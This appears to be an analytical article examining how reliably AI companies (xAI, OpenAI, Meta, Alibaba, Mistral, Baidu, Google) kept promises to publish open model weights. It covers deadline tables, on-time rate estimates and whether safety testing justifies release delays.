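Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks without improving it as much at other work. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI acknowledges the same pattern and says it may make its own estimate too small. Tuning probably has less effect on the comparison between Grok 2.5 and Grok 4, since xAI made both, but it may make the Chinese models' lead over Grok 2.5 look somewhat too large.

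Test settings add more uncertainty. The 62 points for Muse Spark 1.3 came from a high reasoning setting that only Meta's partners could use at first, and the 57 for Muse Spark 1.2 came from the paid version, before Meta gave the open one extra safety training. Epoch AI likewise scored Grok 2 as a closed product. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range for gpt-oss-120b, 135.3 to 148.0, overlaps with its range for o3-pro. The ranges for Grok 2 and Grok 4 are far apart, so the gap between those models is much more certain.

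All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not yet launched. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss-120b, which widened the score gap from 7.3 to 9.2 points. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 13 days after Gemma 3, and the gap grew from 4.6 points to 13.9. Both companies were almost certainly already testing the stronger model when they released the open one.

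## How reliable the promised dates have been

Developers met the deadline on seven of ten dated promises to publish a model's weights if vague deadlines are read generously, and on only four if they are read strictly. Even on the generous reading, developers published the weights of Grok 2 and Muse Spark 1.2 late, and xAI still appears not to have published Grok 3's weights.

### Turning vague wording into deadlines

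Only Baidu named an exact day in its original announcement, so most deadlines have to be worked out from looser phrases. Here, "a few" and "the coming" mean three to six of whatever unit follows, so "the next few weeks" means 21 to 42 days and "the coming months" means 91 to 183 days. A promise for a particular week is due between that Friday and Sunday, and a promise for a particular month is due on its last day. "About 6 months" means six months to a little over eight. "Soon" is too vague to set a deadline.

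In the table, the first figure in each range uses the latest reasonable deadline and the second uses the earliest.

| Speaker | Date | Model | Wording | Kind of promise | Outcome | Slip in days | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 August 2019 | GPT-2, full size | "in a few months" | Loosely dated | On time | −106 to −14 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Meta | 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 34B | "delaying" | Named model, no date | Superseded | – | – |
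| Musk | 11 March 2024 | Grok-1 | "This week" | Dated | On time | 0 to 2 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Google | 14 May 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | In June | Dated | On time | −3 | 0.9 |
| Baidu | 14 February 2025 | Ernie 4.5 | "from June 30" | Dated | On time | 0 | 1.0 |
| Musk | 17 February 2025 | Grok 2 | Once Grok 3 is "mature and stable" | Conditional | Released after 187 days | – | – |
| Alibaba | 24 February 2025 | QwQ-Max, Qwen2.5-Max | "planned soon" | Named models, no date | Superseded | – | – |
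| Alibaba | 24 February 2025 | QwQ-32B | Promised in the same post | Named model, no date | Released after 9 days | – | – |
| Altman | 31 March 2025 | gpt-oss | "in the coming months" | Loosely dated | On time, unless due in June | −56 to 36 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Meta | 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Not yet | Named model, no date | Superseded | – | – |
| Mistral | 7 May 2025 | Something "large" | "over the next few weeks" | Statement of hope | Large 3 released after 209 days | 167 to 188, if counted | 5.0 to 10.0, if counted |
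| Musk | About 6 August 2025 | Grok 2 | "next week" | Dated | Late | 6 to 8 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Musk | 23 August 2025 | Grok 3 | "in about 6 months" | Loosely dated | Overdue on 5 December 2026 | At least 219 to 285 | At least 1.9 to 2.5 |
| Mistral | 2 December 2025 | Large 3, reasoning version | "coming soon" | Named model, no date | Superseded | – | – |
| Alibaba | 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | The following week | Dated | On time | −4 to −2 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
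| Meta | 10 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | "in the next few weeks" | Loosely dated | Late | 24 to 45 | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| Mistral | 6 October 2026 | Large 4 | "by the end of the month" | Dated | On time | −2 to 2 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The table leaves out promises to publish code, remarks that specified neither a model nor a time, and later statements that only repeated or postponed an earlier promise.

For the ten dated promises, the median is one day early on the generous readings and two days late on the strict ones. The averages are 8 and 36 days late, but without Grok 3 they are 16 days early and 8 days late.

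Press reports sometimes make a promise sound firmer than it was. In February 2025 Musk said Grok 3 would probably be stable "within a few months", and that xAI would then open-source Grok 2. TechSpot reported that xAI would release Grok 2 "in the coming months", although Musk had only estimated when Grok 3 would be stable. If xAI had promised to release Grok 2 within six months, a generous reading of TechSpot's phrase, it would have been about four days late.

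### Two cases in full

On 31 March 2025, OpenAI promised a release in "the coming months". The Decoder later reported a target of June, which the promise had not mentioned. That target happens to fit the strict reading of "the coming months", because 30 June is 91 days after the promise.

```
promised wait = 31 March to 30 June    =  91 days
actual wait   = 31 March to 5 August   = 127 days
slip          = 127 - 91               =  36 days
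wait ratio    = 127 / 91               = 1.40
```

People waited 40% longer for the release than the June target implied. On 10 June, Altman posted that it would come "later this summer". If that meant by the end of August, the release was 26 days early.

June was an ambitious target. Fidelity's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* quotes Altman saying on the day of the promise that OpenAI still had "some decisions to make". The company planned to gather developers' views in San Francisco, then in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and then let developers try early prototypes. To meet that target, it would have had to do all this, finish the model and test it within three months.

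Grok 3 was already on sale when Musk promised it. Dey (2025), in *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, reported the timing as "roughly six months", so readers at the time had fair warning that it was approximate. With exactly six months as the deadline, the figures on 5 December 2026 are:

```
promised wait = 23 August 2025 to 23 February 2026  = 184 days
wait so far   = 23 August 2025 to 5 December 2026   = 469 days
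slip          = 469 - 184                           = at least 285 days
wait ratio    = 469 / 184                           = at least 2.55
```

If xAI still hasn't released the model by 6 December, 470 days will have passed since the promise, and the release will be 286 days late. Even with a deadline of the end of April 2026, it would be more than seven months late.

Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as closed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Grok 4.5, launched on 8 July, as the company's first model since it went public, so the sale of SpaceX shares no longer explains the delay in open-sourcing Grok 3 well.

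The delay also makes the model less useful. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task the best closed models can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, doubles every 5.5 months. If that pace held throughout, that length more than tripled during Grok 3's slip but grew by only 10% to 20% during Meta's slip of 24 to 45 days.

### How often companies have been on time

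The earlier estimate applied Laplace's rule of succession to the two promises known by the end of 2024. There are now ten cases, seven of them on time, so the rule puts the chance that the next promise will be kept on time at (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 67%. If OpenAI is held to June, its promise counts as late and the estimate falls to 58%.

| Way of counting | On time | Promises | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
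| Generous readings | 7 | 10 | 67% |
| The same, with gpt-oss due in June | 6 | 10 | 58% |
| The same as the first row, with Mistral's 2025 hint counted as a promise | 7 | 11 | 62% |
| Strict readings throughout | 4 | 10 | 42% |
| Musk's promises only, generous readings | 1 | 3 | 40% |
| Everyone else's, generous readings | 6 | 7 | 78% |

Each reclassified promise moves the estimate by about eight percentage points. The strict count drops to four because Grok-1 came out on a Sunday, Large 4 came out two days after the date reported in the press, and gpt-oss came out after June. The first two delays would have harmed few users, yet each lowers the estimate as much as Grok 3's nine-month delay.

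Even if everyone agreed on the classifications, ten cases would be too few for a precise estimate. If every success rate from 0% to 100% is assumed equally likely at the start, as in Laplace's rule, seven successes out of ten give a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 44% and 86%. A company could plausibly have this record whether it tends to be late half the time or only a fifth of the time.

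The true uncertainty is larger still, because the calculation treats the ten promises as independent when several are related. Musk made three of them. He set a date for Grok 2 just after OpenAI published gpt-oss, and promised Grok 3 later the same month. Alibaba and Meta made their 2026 promises a week apart, under pressure from many of the same competitors.

The cases aren't a random sample either. They come from large companies whose announcements reporters followed, and they include Grok 3 partly because people complained about it. A small developer that promised weights and then quietly dropped the plan would probably be missing. Missing such cases makes companies look more reliable than they are, while the attention paid to Musk makes them look less reliable, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The evidence supports little more than the rough conclusion that companies released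 models on time more often than not, if the wording of their promises is read generously.

### What separates kept promises from missed ones

The length of the promised wait explains little about whether companies met their dates. xAI was late with Grok 2 after promising it for the following week, while Baidu released Ernie 4.5 on time after four and a half months. The longest promised wait, for Grok 3, did end in the worst miss. But it is also the only one longer than six months on the strict reading, and only by one day, so there is no way to tell whether even longer promises would fail more often.

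A calendar date is a better sign that a company will keep its promise. Companies kept all three promises that named a day or a month, two of the three that named a week, and two of the four that used a phrase such as "a few weeks" or "about 6 months". As with Baidu and Alibaba, though, companies may have named precise dates because they already expected to meet them.

Between them, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral promised to release six models without giving dates, and have released one, QwQ-32B. Newer models superseded the other five. No dated promise has ended this way so far, although xAI's promise to release Grok 3 could if the company offers a later Grok instead.

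Developers were on time with all four models they had not finished or launched when they made the promise (Gemma 2 27B, Ernie 4.5, gpt-oss and Large 4), but with only three of the six that already existed. The likeliest reason is that an unfinished model has a team working towards its launch, and the open release is part of that launch. Publishing an old model is an extra job for people who are busy with the next one, as Musk suggested with his excuse about "fighting fires".

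The presence of a successor best matches which models were late. Grok 2 and Muse Spark 1.2 had stronger replacements on sale before their weights came out, and Grok 3 already has one while its weights remain unreleased. Of the seven models released on time, only Ernie 4.5 had a newer model alongside it, which was a faster version of the same generation. Meta's successor may have appeared before the weights only because the release was late. That can't be true of the two Grok models, because xAI had already replaced them when Musk gave the dates.

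This fits poorly with the idea that companies will readily give away models they no longer sell as their best. A company loses less by releasing a replaced model, but it also gains less by hurrying because fewer people are asking for it. Baidu and Mistral kept their dates when an open release was central to how they presented a new model.

Who makes the promise also seems to matter, but Musk made both of the promises about models that were already out of date, and he accounts for two of the three misses. Three promises are too few to show whether the cause is Musk, xAI or the age of the models. With ten cases and five possible explanations, some pattern was bound to appear by chance, so the successor pattern is worth checking against future promises but isn't yet reliable enough to predict them.

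### Musk's other forecasts

Musk has made many more predictions about his companies' products than about open weights, and they help show how reliable his dates are. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), published on 13 August, reported his forecast that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks. The model came out on 21 September, 39 days after the article. The wait was at least 1.4 times as long as the upper end of his forecast and 1.9 times as long as the lower end.

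Grok 3 launched late, in February 2025 instead of 2024. Elon Musk's predictions about cars have missed by much more. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla didn't begin its small paid service until June 2025.

Musk's ratio for Grok 4.7 is close to the one for his "next week" promise about Grok 2. If the same ratio had applied to Grok 3's weights, xAI would have published them between early May and the end of July 2026. Musk's usual optimism could therefore account for several months of the delay, but not all of it. This supports the view that xAI had another reason to hold the model back.

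The comparison is limited because a launch like Grok 4.7 earns money, which gives xAI a strong reason to finish it, while nobody pays for the weights of Grok 3. Musk can also be quick, as when xAI published the code of Grok Build within a day of his promise. His record is no reason to discount the dates given by other companies, such as Baidu and Google.

### Late software and voluntary commitments

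Software companies were missing launch dates long before anyone promised to publish model weights. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), the marketing researchers Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied "vaporware", software that arrives long after its announced date. Using a game-theoretic model and data on software launches, they argued that some firms announce products early on purpose, to discourage competitors from entering the market.

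A promise of open weights could work in a similar way. A start-up has less reason to train a model if a large company is about to give away a better one, and developers may put off adopting a rival's model. Altman made nearly this argument to OpenAI's board in 2022, but he was describing an actual release, and an announcement alone would have a weaker effect. Moonshot and Alibaba still published strong models between OpenAI's promise in March 2025 and the release of gpt-oss.

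Announcing a release can also improve a company's standing before it delivers anything. Mozilla's ranking of the ten best models on 1 September 2026 used three labels: open weights, closed, and "Weights promised, not shipped". The third label presumably described Muse Spark 1.2. If so, Meta's promise set it apart from the closed developers six weeks before anyone could download the model.

The closest comparison within AI is with safety pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The average company scored just over half the available points, and OpenAI did best with 83%. Companies did worst on securing their unreleased weights against theft, averaging 17%.

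Those scores can't be compared directly with the 67% estimate for open releases. The study gave points for what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't say so would score badly. It also covered duties with no end date. A promise to publish weights is much easier to judge, because the files are either available or not. If companies still miss such promises, outsiders have even less reason to trust their vaguer ones.

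### Does lateness show that promises are cheap?

Critics of these promises argue that companies lose nothing by making or breaking them. No court or regulator appears to have penalised a developer for publishing weights late. Users haven't paid for the promised files, so they have no refund to claim, and a company can get favourable headlines both when it makes the promise and when it releases the model. Musk had to admit under oath that xAI's advanced models were still closed, but xAI did not publish Grok 3 afterwards.

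On this view, a promise is only as reliable as the company's interest in keeping it. The record largely fits. Baidu wanted to win back users, Mistral was marketing access that nobody could revoke, and Google designs Gemma to be given away. Failing to deliver would have hurt each company's plans, whereas xAI has lost nothing obvious by withholding Grok 3.

One defence of missed dates is that a responsible developer should delay a release if its safety tests aren't finished. When Altman postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, he wrote, "This is new for us and we want to get it right." BGR, which quoted the post, accepted safety as a good reason for the delay. *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes the model as a plausible source of misuse and disinformation. Part of the entry is machine-written, and it isn't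 an official OECD position.

If critics treated every late release as a broken promise, they would push companies to publish before they were ready. A delay of a few weeks does little harm compared with a mistake in published weights, which is permanent. Companies might also stop making promises, which would leave outsiders with less information than they have now.

But a company can schedule time for testing. OpenAI knew in March 2025 that it would have to test an open model, and Mistral in 2026 fitted further training and outside attacks on Large 4 into the 23 days before release. Safety testing explains why weights come out after a model is ready, but it explains a missed date only if the tests take longer than expected or reveal a problem. A company that gives this reason can say which of the two happened.

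By that standard, the late releases look quite different. OpenAI gave its reason for the July postponement at the time and later published a study that largely supports it. Meta's extra safety training plausibly took weeks, but Meta never cited it as the cause of the delay. xAI doesn't appear to have offered any safety reason for Grok 3's delay.

The critics are right that nothing outside the company enforces these dates. But some delays are worthwhile, as the defenders argue, so outsiders can tell little from a missed date alone. They can better judge whether a delay is justified if the company explains it, sets a new date and shows its test results. After nine months without an explanation, they can reasonably guess that safety testing isn't what is holding up the release.

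### When an older model is good at hacking

The safety case for delay grows stronger as models get better at finding and exploiting security flaws. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, which gives a rough idea of how long a delay would need to be.

Suppose a developer launches the best closed model for hacking and later publishes its weights. Other open models would match it four to seven months after its launch anyway, so the release gives attackers a head start of four to seven months minus the time the developer waited to publish.

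| Lag before the weights come out | Head start for attackers |
|---|---|
| None | 4 to 7 months |
| 2.3 months, as with Muse Spark Open | 1.7 to 4.7 months |
| 6 months | Up to 1 month |
| 12 months, as with Grok 2.5 | None |

These figures are upper limits for most real releases, because few models lead the field when they launch. Muse Spark 1.2 did not, so Meta gave attackers less of a head start than the table suggests, if any. The calculation still supports waiting about six months before open-sourcing a leading model, but it doesn't justify withholding Grok 3, which is nearly two years old and well behind models that anyone can download.

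Delaying a release also gives defenders time. Software companies can use the hosted model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers get a copy. But some organisations take years to install updates, so a few months of delay helps well-prepared organisations much more than it helps a small hospital with old equipment.

The absolute level of risk matters too, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in their gpt-oss study. The models they tested in 2025 failed to break into simulated networks unaided, so a year-old model published then was of limited use to a serious attacker. A flagship model launched in late 2026 will be as capable of hacking a year later as it is today.

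Mozilla estimates that open models generally lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also finds that the length of task open models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated and rejected a ban in the summer of 2026. A later ban could prevent a company from keeping a promise it made in good faith.

A promise to publish every flagship model a set time after launch is therefore riskier than it was when Musk announced xAI's general approach in February 2025. OpenAI's August 2019 wording for GPT-2 is a better example to follow, because it gave a rough time and named in advance the findings that would change the plan. A developer could do the same today by naming the model, the month and the cyber test results that would stop the release. If it missed the month, outsiders could ask to see the results.
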